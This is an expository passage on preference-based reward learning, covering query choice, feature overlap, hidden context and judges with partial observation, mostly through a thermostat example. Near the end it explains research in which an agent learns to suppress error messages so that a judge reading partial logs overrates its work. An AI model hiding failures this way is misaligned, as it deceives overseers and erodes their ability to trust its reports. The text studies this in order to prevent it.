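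Omitting a query does not always affect the policy. If the occupant has already preferred comfortable to both cold and hot, comparing cold with hot would help complete the order but could not change which reading is best. For a single step with 100 options, finding the best one takes 99 noiseless comparisons, far fewer than the 525 needed to sort them all.

### Large differences and small ones

When choices are noisy, the learner has to repeat each query to estimate its probability. Let p be the probability that a person prefers the first trajectory. After N answers, the standard error of the estimated log-odds is about

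1 / √( N p(1 − p) ).

Estimating the log-odds to a given precision takes the fewest answers when p, the probability that one trajectory is preferred to the other, is ½, because p(1 − p) is largest there. A standard error of 0.1 requires about 400 answers if the two trajectories are equally good, 510 if their returns differ by 1, and 15,000 if they differ by 5.

Drago and colleagues call the smallest value of p(1 − p) in a set of queries its index, V. In their bound, the number of answers needed for a given accuracy grows as 1/V², though the standard error above suggests growth closer to 1/V. For a single step, the best basis compares each state-action pair with its neighbour when the pairs are ranked by reward. They find this counterintuitive because one would expect large differences to be more informative about what people want. They suggest that the result may reflect a limitation of the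 Bradley–Terry model for this task.

Whether a large difference in reward helps the learner depends on what it is trying to find. If it only needs to know which of two trajectories is better, a few answers are usually enough when the difference is large, while a difference of 0.1 takes about 1,600 answers before the average preference is two standard errors from an even split. To measure the size of the difference, the learner needs the person to sometimes choose the worse trajectory, which is rare when the difference is large.

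The most similar pairs aren't always best for measuring a single difference either. Measuring a difference of 5 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 15,000 answers if the learner compares the two trajectories directly, but about 5,700 if it compares each with a third trajectory halfway between them. Splitting the difference into five steps of 1 takes about 12,700, because the errors of all five estimates add up.

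The learner doesn't know the best basis in advance, so Drago and colleagues propose an algorithm that searches for one. It treats trajectories as points in a network and queries as links. It asks each remaining query in turn, estimates p(1 − p), and discards links that are unlikely to belong to a nearly optimal basis. In simulations with nine state-action pairs per step and rewards between 0 and 1, the least demanding search took an average of 342 rounds, with up to 36 queries per step in each round. With rewards up to 5, it took 4,560 rounds, which would require more answers than any person would give. The policies were nearly optimal even at the loosest error tolerance, with a return of 17.85 against a maximum of 17.88 in one setting, but the algorithm collects many more answers than the tolerance requires because it relies on a worst-case analysis.

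### Where no comparison reaches

A flexible reward model makes the problem of missing comparisons worse. Suppose the thermostat's model has one indicator feature per reading, or is a neural network large enough to fit any curve. If no comparison contains a hot hour, the data do not constrain the reward for hot hours. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues prove that if a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories in the data, a model that fits perfectly gives each of them its true return plus the same constant. They note that this result does not cover trajectories outside the data.

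The comparisons must also link all the temperatures together. If people compare cold with comfortable and hot with very hot, but never compare across the two groups, each group has its own unknown constant added to its rewards. The best temperature then remains unknown even though every temperature appears in the data.

To predict the reward of something nobody has compared, the learner has to assume a connection with something people have compared. Suppose the thermostat can now hold any temperature from 0 to 2, and the true comfort curve is 2x − x². Here are three assumptions and what they allow:

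- Smoothness: if the reward changes by at most 2 per unit of temperature, linked comparisons at every 0.1 determine the whole curve to within 0.1, up to a constant. Comparisons of 0 with 1 alone would only show that the reward at x = 2 is at most 2 higher than at x = 1, so they could not rule out a hot room.
- Shape: if comfort has a single peak, learning that x = 1.5 is worse than x = 1 rules out every temperature above 1.5, because comfort must keep falling.
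- A formula: if the reward is w₁x + w₂x², comparisons of 0 with 0.5 and 0 with 1 determine both weights, and the model correctly predicts a reward of 0 at x = 2.

A formula allows the most extrapolation, but it also magnifies errors. Let a be the measured difference in reward between x = 1 and x = 0, and b the difference between x = 0.5 and x = 0. The quadratic model then predicts a difference of 5a − 8b between x = 2 and x = 1. With 1,000 answers for each pair, the standard error of this prediction is about 0.65. The true difference is −1, so the model would rank hot above comfortable in about 6% of data sets. If people compared hot with comfortable directly, 1,000 answers would reduce the standard error to 0.07.

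More answers can reduce that error but cannot test the assumption. If comfort followed the quadratic up to x = 1 and then stayed at 1, comparisons below x = 1 would be the same. The model would still predict that a hot room is uncomfortable, with more confidence as the data grew.

### Overlap in the features

This problem arises constantly with language models, because people can compare only a tiny fraction of possible answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, use ideas from causal inference to explain when preferences between some texts can predict preferences between others. They assume what they call latent sufficiency: the reward depends on a prompt and its response only through a set of underlying features, such as topic, length and factual correctness.

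The second main assumption, latent positivity or overlap, is that every combination of features of the prompt and the two responses has some chance of appearing in the data. The preference for an unseen pair of texts then equals the average preference among observed pairs with the same features. This equality also requires that the people who judge one kind of text do not differ systematically from those who judge another. The reward may be any function of the features, and its form need not be known in advance.

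In one example, the reward has a peak, like the thermostat's. Within each task, the reward is quadratic in conciseness. The best level of conciseness is intermediate, but higher for summaries than for creative writing. Comparisons of summaries can only identify the best level for summaries, so the rank condition requires people to compare responses that vary enough in conciseness in both tasks.

The Bradley–Terry model does not require full overlap. Comparisons of comfortable with cold and of comfortable with hot determine the preference between cold and hot, even if cold and hot are never compared directly. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar acknowledge that their assumptions are sufficient but not necessary.

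Weak overlap can cause trouble even when the reward is identifiable. One experiment tested this with UltraFeedback, a data set of language model responses with scores for truthfulness and instruction following. The true reward was one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and preferences were generated from it. The reward models received only the texts as input. The training sets differed in how strongly the two scores were correlated, and the new test examples had either the same correlation as the training set or a negative one.

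| Correlation in training | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, negative correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, so the third row is close to what a designer would get without intervening. Testing on similar examples would barely reveal the problem. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the drop as a statistical difficulty, because unlimited data could still separate the two features. In a linear model with equally variable features, the variation that separates them is proportional to 1 minus their correlation. At a correlation of 0.9, estimating the difference between the two weights would take roughly ten times as many comparisons as at 0.

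The other experiment removed the overlap completely. Its data set had prompts that sought help and prompts that tried to provoke harmful answers, with synthetic labels ranking each pair of responses by helpfulness and by harmlessness. When responses in the training data were judged only by helpfulness for help-seeking prompts and only by harmlessness for harmful prompts, all three models tested scored just below 55% on the opposite combinations. They did better when training included some of those combinations.

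A model with a shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective did better than one that received the objective as an extra input. Training the shared representation to hide which objective the person had used improved performance further. However, none of these designs could make up for a complete lack of overlap, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately varying the features when collecting data.

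### Choosing comparisons and environments

In active preference learning, the learner chooses each comparison, usually by how much it expects the answer to reduce its uncertainty about the weights. Suppose the thermostat's learner considers the weight vectors (1, 0) and (2, −1) equally likely. Both predict that the occupant will prefer comfortable to cold with probability 0.73, so asking about that pair gives no information about which is correct. For comfortable against hot, they predict probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73, and one answer gives 0.16 bits on average. Comparing a whole comfortable day with a whole hot day gives almost a full bit, because the two vectors predict opposite answers with near certainty. Large differences are useful here because the learner only has to decide between two possibilities.

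*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar calculation to teach robots. It samples possible weights from the learner's current beliefs, keeps a varied selection, and computes the best trajectory for each. It then shows the person the pair of trajectories with the highest expected information. In the thermostat example, the weights (1, 0) would produce a hot room and (2, −1) a comfortable one, and the learner needs a comparison between those two outcomes.

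CRED also changes the environment. If an old heater cannot warm the room beyond x = 1, no trajectory can include a hot hour, so the rank of X cannot reach 2. A simulation with a stronger heater removes this limit. CRED searches for the environment that allows the most informative comparison, for example by changing the wind around a simulated lunar lander, the objects on a table, or the surfaces of a delivery robot's roads.

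With ten simulated users per task, the final correlation between learned and true rewards was 0.998 for the lander, 0.979 for the table and 0.906 for the delivery robot. A baseline that kept the environment fixed and explored around the best policy for its average belief stopped improving at a correlation of about 0.6. Removing either the environment search or the sampled weights lowered final accuracy or slowed learning. Choosing environments at random also did worse than CRED, except when combined with random trajectories in the delivery task.

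Tung and colleagues then asked 25 people to answer six queries per task and method. The median correlation was 0.97 for the table task and 0.78 for the delivery task, compared with 0.75 and 0.57 for random trajectories in random environments. The difference for the table task was not statistically significant. The participants followed instructions about what to prefer, so the study measured how well the method recovered an assigned reward. The search also takes a lot of computation, because every candidate environment requires a new set of trajectories.

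### Asking about neglected features

People may overlook a feature even when the trajectories vary in it. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) addresses this problem for robots that have already learned from demonstrations. Someone who shows a robot how to carry coffee may keep the cup away from a laptop but give little thought to its distance from people. The demonstrations then give a misleading weight for that distance, which a standard learner uses its first queries to correct.

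The method first estimates which features the person taught well in the demonstrations, which the person neglected, and which are irrelevant. It keeps the learned weights for the first group, treats the weights for the second as unknown, and sets the weights for the third close to zero. It then uses the usual calculation of expected information to select trajectories that differ in the neglected features. The robot can also tell the person which features to consider when answering.

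In simulations of a robot arm carrying a utensil or a cup, Merker and colleagues measured the true reward of the 20 trajectories that each learner rated highest. Without explanations, their method outperformed standard active learning by an average of 13.0% after five queries and 11.3% after ten. The largest gain was 30.8%, after four queries in a task where the demonstrations had neglected both the distance to a person and whether the utensil pointed at them.

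A study with 12 people found that the revised starting beliefs and the explanations both improved the learned reward, and that each helped more when combined with the other. However, the researchers gave the robot the correct list of neglected features. In the simulations, the robot had to estimate the list. When it wrongly treated a well-taught feature as neglected, it discarded useful information, which initially led to worse choices.

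Explanations can also leave gaps in the feedback. If the occupant judges only temperature, as instructed, how much heating cost a comfortable hour is worth cannot be inferred from the answers. In simulations with one neglected feature, learning with explanations improved quickly and then declined for this reason. Merker and colleagues suggest having the person consider more features as the learner becomes more certain, but leave this to future work.

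Both methods assume that the reward is linear in the available features when they choose queries. Pairs with equal feature totals can reveal nonlinearity in the reward, but their expected information is zero under this assumption, so a designer has to add them deliberately.

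## When the reward depends on something that is not observed

Better features and better comparisons can recover a reward only if it is a function of the recorded data. Comfort that peaks at a middle temperature is such a function when temperature is recorded. But if comfort also depends on whether the occupant is asleep, and nobody records sleep, no feature computed from temperature can represent the reward.

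Suppose the thermostat can hold x = 0 or x = 1. While the occupant is awake, which is 70% of the time, a comfortable hour is worth 1 more than a cold one. While they are asleep, a cold hour is worth 3 more than a comfortable one. Each morning the occupant compares two ways of heating one past hour, and remembers whether they slept through it. Their choices follow the Bradley–Terry rule in both states, but the learner sees only the temperatures. The share of choices that favour x = 1 is

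0.7 · σ(1) + 0.3 · σ(−3) ≈ 0.512 + 0.014 ≈ 0.53,

while the average advantage of x = 1 is

0.7 · 1 − 0.3 · 3 = −0.2.

The learner fits a reward difference of ln(0.526/0.474) ≈ 0.10 in favor of heat, so it heats the room, although a cold room is better by 0.2 an hour on average. The logistic function levels off, so a strong preference changes the pooled share only slightly more than a moderate one does. If the sleeper minded heat ten times as much, the share would fall only from 0.526 to 0.512.

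More comparisons of this pair would not help, because heating is wrong for this occupant but would be right for another who makes the same pooled choices. That other occupant feels the same asleep or awake and values a comfortable hour at 0.10 more than a cold one.

### A missing variable or a missing curve

Both problems can make a model fit badly and make its weights change from one part of the data to another. One way to tell them apart is to ask about the same pair at different times. If comfort is a curve in temperature, the probability of each answer stays the same. Here the occupant prefers x = 1 with probability 0.73 for waking hours and 0.05 for sleeping ones, so sorting the answers by time of day would show a large difference.

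The cycle test can also help when there are at least three readings. Let the rewards at x = 0 (cold), 1 (comfortable) and 2 (hot) be 0, 1 and 0 for waking hours, and 0, −3 and −6 for sleeping hours. The pooled log-odds are 0.10 for comfortable over cold and 0.62 for cold over hot. If a single reward curve explained the choices, the log-odds for comfortable over hot would be the sum, 0.72. They are 1.37, so no function of temperature fits all three numbers. Assuming the wrong choice rule could produce the same mismatch, so the test narrows down the possible causes but does not identify which one is responsible.

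### What pooled choices add up to

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but is not an input to the reward model. It can be a variable such as sleep, the identity of the person answering, or the criterion that person was told to apply. The paper also treats random errors as hidden context.

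They prove that a Bradley–Terry fit to such data ranks options by their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins against the others. The theorem assumes that people compare all pairs equally often and that the learner can give each option any score. It follows from the score equation. At the best fit, each option's average win rate in the model equals its win rate in the data. An option with a higher score also has a higher win rate in the model, so the scores and the Borda counts put the options in the same order. (They add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the order.)

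| Reading x | Reward awake | Reward asleep | Average reward | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | −0.2 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0 | −6 | −1.8 | 0.28 |

The learner would rank x = 1 first, but x = 0 has the highest average reward. In a higher-stakes example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot learns not to mention the grant, which helps the majority slightly but seriously harms the students who need it.

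The learner can pick the wrong option even when the majority prefers the option with the higher average reward in every pair. For example, an occupant might be ill 60% of the time and then value cold, comfortable and hot hours at 0, 1 and 10, but value them at 1, 2 and 0 the rest of the time. If this occupant never errs, hot beats each of the others in 60% of comparisons, and comfortable always beats cold. The majority therefore agrees with the average rewards, 0.4, 1.4 and 6, on every pair. But the Borda count is 0.7 for comfortable and 0.6 for hot, so the learner picks the comfortable room. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

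They also prove that no learning algorithm can always recover the order of average rewards from comparisons with hidden context. Suppose, for example, that the first occupant never errs, so that 70% of choices favour x = 1. Changing the sleeper's preference for cold from 3 to 2 leaves those choices the same but changes the average advantage of x = 1 from −0.2 to 0.1. Any algorithm must give the same answer in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

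The learned order still matches the order of the average rewards if the hidden context adds an independent random amount to each option's reward, drawn from the same distribution for every option, and that distribution meets a mild condition. Passing moods might affect rewards this way, but sleep doesn't, because it lowers the value of warm hours in particular.

To detect hidden context, Siththaranjan and colleagues train a model that gives each option a distribution of rewards instead of a single number. They then calculate r², the share of the variation in reward that the observed features explain. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a data set in which people judged half the chatbot responses by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but 0.53 when they pooled the two without labeling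 them.

A learner can also use the spread in rewards to be more cautious. On prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers, an ordinary reward model trained on the pooled data preferred the harmful response 25.1% of the time. Penalising responses with widely spread rewards cut this to 13.4% at best, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

However, detecting hidden context does not recover the average reward. When fitted to the two-reading thermostat, the version with normal distributions gives x = 1 the higher mean whatever the spreads are, because x = 1 wins more than half of the comparisons.

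### Recording the context, and sensing it

The direct remedy is to record whether the occupant was asleep, with z = 1 for asleep and z = 0 for awake. Adding z as a feature changes nothing by itself, because both options in a comparison concern the same hour and z cancels. The model needs the product xz. The reward

r = x − 4xz

gives x = 1 an advantage of 1 for waking hours and −3 for sleeping ones. Once someone records the missing variable, the remaining problem is a missing curve, and features can supply that.

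Recorded context helps even if the thermostat can't detect sleep. The designer can estimate the two differences separately, average them with weights of 0.7 and 0.3, and correctly leave the room cold. This assumes that the records include every variable that changes the occupant's preferences, and that the weights describe the hours in which the thermostat will run. If the designer took the weights from a survey in which only 10% of the questions concerned sleeping hours, the average would be 0.6 and the thermostat would heat the room.

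A sensor that the thermostat can read while running is worth more, because the thermostat can then heat the room only while the occupant is awake. This earns 0.7 an hour more than always leaving the room cold. An imperfect substitute, such as a clock, may do almost as well. Suppose night makes up 40% of the hours, and the occupant sleeps through three quarters of the night and never during the day. A thermostat with only a clock could heat the room by day and leave it cold at night, which would earn 0.6 an hour more than always leaving it cold.

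The reward model and the policy can need different information. In the simulated feeding task described earlier, the reward model had to observe the food but the policy did not.

### Inferring a state that no sensor shows

When no sensor shows the hidden state directly, a learner can estimate it from indirect evidence, such as readings from a motion detector. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) analyses this approach. The learner has a model of how the hidden state changes and what observations it produces. After every step, it uses Bayes' rule to update its belief, which is a probability for each possible state. It then averages the reward features over that belief and fits their weights to preferences.

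They assume that the reward is linear in features of the hidden state and the action. This covers the sleeping occupant, whose reward x − 4xz is linear in x and xz. If the thermostat assigns probability 0.3 to the occupant being asleep, the average features at x = 1 are 1 and 0.3, and the expected reward is 1 − 4 · 0.3 = −0.2. As when adding up hours, the learner has to apply any nonlinear function before averaging over the hidden state.

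Their main theorem bounds the error in the fitted weights, measured in directions that the comparisons cover. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

√d / (ρ√N) + T F (1 + T F W) ε / (ρ√ζ) + W√ζ,

where d is the number of features, N the number of comparisons and T the number of steps in a trajectory. F and W are upper limits on the lengths of the feature and weight vectors, and ε is the average belief error per step. The regularisation constant ζ keeps the problem well behaved when the comparisons cover some directions poorly. Zolnouri and Cayci set it roughly in proportion to ε.

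The first term is sampling error, which shrinks as people answer more questions. The second comes from wrong beliefs and the third from regularisation, and more answers don't reduce either. With the paper's choice of ζ, the last two terms shrink in proportion to √ε when ε is small, so halving them requires beliefs that are four times as accurate.

The constant ρ = 1/(2 + e^(2TFW) + e^(−2TFW)) makes the guarantee very weak for long trajectories. With FW = 1, ρ is about 0.1 for a one-hour trajectory but below 10⁻²⁰ for a 24-hour one.

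The bound on ε has a demanding condition of its own. Let κ_P measure how much the distributions of the next state overlap for different current states, and κ_Φ how much the distributions of observations overlap for different states. Both are 1 for complete overlap. The theorem requires

(1 − κ_P)(4 − 3κ_Φ) < 1,

which ensures that errors in the belief fade instead of building up. Say the occupant falls asleep in 9% of waking hours and wakes in 21% of sleeping ones, which keeps them awake 70% of the time. Then κ_P is 0.3, and the condition holds only if κ_Φ is above 0.857. A motion detector that is right 80% of the time has a κ_Φ of 0.4, so the theorem gives no guarantee for it. It would apply to a detector that is right 55% of the time, which is nearly useless. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that the condition can be conservative when the state changes slowly or predictably.

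They remark that, for nonlinear rewards, one could add an approximation error to the bound and carry it through. They suggest large neural networks as a possible reward class but do not work this out. Such an error term would have the same limits as the one in Nika and colleagues' bound.

The assumption about people is more restrictive than linearity. Their choices must follow the Bradley–Terry rule applied to expected rewards under the correct belief given the learner's observations. An occupant who has only the motion detector's record and correctly infers the probability of sleep from it would satisfy this. If that probability is 0.3, they would choose x = 1 over x = 0 with probability σ(−0.2) ≈ 0.45. The occupant who remembers whether they slept chooses it 53% of the time, so improving the learner's beliefs would not remove the error caused by pooling.

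### When the judge sees less than the learner

The person answering may instead lack information that the learner has. Suppose the occupant's rewards for cold, comfortable and hot are 0, 1 and 0 at all hours. The occupant is away from home and judges past hours from a log that shows only "cold" or "warm", where "warm" covers both comfortable (x = 1) and hot (x = 2). The learner has the exact temperatures.

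Lang and colleagues model such a judge through beliefs. For each record o, the judge has a probability for every sequence of states that might lie behind it. Arranging these probabilities in a matrix Bel, with one row per record, makes (Bel G)(o) the return that the judge expects given o. The probability of preferring o to o′ is then

σ( β [ (Bel G)(o) − (Bel G)(o′) ] ).

If the occupant thinks a warm morning hour is comfortable with probability 0.8 and hot with probability 0.2, they value it at 0.8, because a comfortable hour is worth 1 and a hot hour 0. A learner that assumes the occupant saw the temperature will give every warm hour a reward of 0.8. A room that is always hot then ties for best under the learned reward, although its true reward is zero.

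Lang and colleagues prove that this kind of error leads to at least one of two faults when each state always produces the same record. Compared with a policy that is best only in reality, any policy that is best only in appearance either looks better while causing the judge to overestimate it more, or gives up real reward to reduce the judge's underestimation, or does both.

In one example, an agent has installed graphics drivers, worth 1, and can try to install CUDA, a software toolkit. Trying to install CUDA adds 10 if it succeeds and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure subtracts 6. With an even chance of success, the expected return is 3.5 for the normal command and 3 for the one that suppresses errors. When the log mentions only the drivers, the judge thinks it equally likely that the agent stopped there or hid a failure. The judge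 therefore estimates the expected return from suppressing errors at 4.5, so the agent learns to do it.

### What a known belief can recover

Now let the learner know the judge's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that a return function G̃ fits unlimited choices if and only if

G̃ = G + G′ + c, with G′ in ker Bel ∩ im Γ.

Here c is any constant. The kernel, ker Bel, contains the changes in return that average to zero under each of the judge's beliefs. The image, im Γ, contains the returns that some reward on individual states can produce. The feedback determines the return up to a constant and an element of ker Bel ∩ im Γ, the linear subspace they call the ambiguity.

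For the warm morning hour, let the rewards be 0 for cold, a for comfortable and b for hot. The choices establish only that 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8. The true values, a = 1 and b = 0, satisfy this equation, but so do a = 0.5 and b = 2, which make the hot room best. Even with a correct belief model, the choices can't distinguish between the solutions on this line.

It disappears if the judge also compares afternoons and has a different belief about them. If they think a warm afternoon hour is equally likely to be comfortable or hot, the second equation is 0.5a + 0.5b = 0.5, and only a = 1, b = 0 satisfies both equations. The judge still can't tell comfortable from hot in any single record. The solution is unique because the same state has the same reward in the morning and the afternoon, which is the restriction that im Γ expresses.

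The ambiguity remains in the CUDA example. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so the judge's choices depend only on the average of the two rewards, weighted by how likely the judge thinks each case is. If the judge thinks the two cases are equally likely, a reward of 20 with suppression and 0 without it fits the choices as well as a reward of 10 for each. An agent trained on the 20 and 0 rewards would again learn to suppress errors.

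Their other example has no ambiguity. In it, the agent installs Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical computing. With the default settings, a successful NumPy installation leaves the same log as not trying to install it. But logs that the judge can read with certainty determine the value of stopping after Python. The judge's average for the unclear log then gives the value of a silent success.

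Lang and colleagues tested four settings of these examples with a simulated judge. The standard method found the best policy in none of them, while a learner that knew the judge's beliefs found it in three. The theory predicted ambiguity in one of those three, and Lang and colleagues attributed the success there to luck.

They also prove that, where the ambiguity disappears, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes at most a proportional error in the inferred returns. The tolerable error varies by case. If the learner assumes 0.7 instead of 0.8 for the warm morning hour, it infers a = 1.25 and b = −0.25 and still chooses the comfortable room. But if the judge's true morning belief is 0.55, close to the afternoon's 0.5, and the learner assumes 0.48, it infers a = −0.75 and b = 1.75 and overheats the room.

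### Beliefs about features

People rarely assign a probability to every possible sequence of states. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes a belief as a list of feature strengths. Each trajectory has true strengths λ, and each record has believed strengths ε. With the same weights R for both, the true return is λ·R and the judge's valuation is ε·R. The main analysis assumes that the judge can state this valuation as a number, and an appendix extends the analysis to choices in some models.

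The valuations determine the return if the true features of every trajectory are weighted sums of the believed features of the records. This is the rank condition for comparisons, with the judge's believed features replacing the actual ones.

In one of their examples, an evaluator reviews four blocks of code and believes that none has a security vulnerability, though one does. The evaluator's valuations then give no information about vulnerabilities, so a reward that favours vulnerabilities fits those valuations perfectly. Adding a fifth block with a vulnerability that the evaluator notices solves the problem, provided the learner knows which of the two vulnerabilities the evaluator noticed. The evaluator can still miss the earlier one.

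Nobody can write down a person's exact features, so Lang and Forré ask when an imprecise belief model is good enough. They define an assumed model as covering the true one if, for every reward the true model allows, the assumed model allows a reward that matches its return on every trajectory and its valuation of every record. If the assumed model also has no ambiguity of its own, any of its rewards that fits the feedback gives the correct return function.

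One example has a robot hand and a button on a two-by-two grid. Pressing earns 1 when the hand is over the button and nothing otherwise. The judge sees the grid from below, so they can tell the columns apart but not the rows, and they don't see movement commands. They also don't care how the scene is rotated or reflected, so to them there are only three arrangements: the hand is over the button, next to it or diagonal to it.

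A learner could ignore these concepts and assign a separate reward for pressing in each of the 16 exact positions. This model can represent the judge's rewards, but it leaves them ambiguous. For example, the learner could assign a reward for pressing beside the button in one position and an equal penalty for doing so in the mirror-image position. The two positions look the same from below and the judge considers them equally likely, so the reward and penalty cancel out.

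If the learner also assumes that rewards stay the same after any rotation or reflection, the model still covers the judge's rewards and the ambiguity disappears. Both models assume that only pressing can earn a reward. Every episode starts in a diagonal arrangement, so a record of three presses without movement gives the value of pressing there. Two more records determine the other two values. A larger model covers more possible judges but is more likely to be ambiguous, so the learner needs restrictions that it knows to be true.

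Lang and Forré suggest using the internal features of a large AI model as the assumed features. A linear map would have to translate these features into the judge's concepts, both for what happened and for what the judge believes happened. They call the second requirement the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments.

### Showing the judge more

A designer can also give the judge better information instead of modelling the judge's beliefs. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing evaluations based on full observation, which take more effort, with easier ones based on partial records. In the thermostat example, adding one fully observed pair is enough to determine both rewards. If the occupant sees the exact temperatures and compares comfortable with hot, the log-odds give a − b = 1. Combined with 0.8a + 0.2b = 0.8 from the morning log, this gives a = 1 and b = 0.

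That calculation still requires knowing the morning belief. If the occupant sees the exact temperatures in every comparison, the learner needs no belief model, but the occupant must still understand what they see. Lang and colleagues also suggest letting people question the AI system about what happened, which works only if the answers are truthful and in terms they understand. More information would not have helped the code evaluator, who had the entire block of code and still missed the vulnerability.
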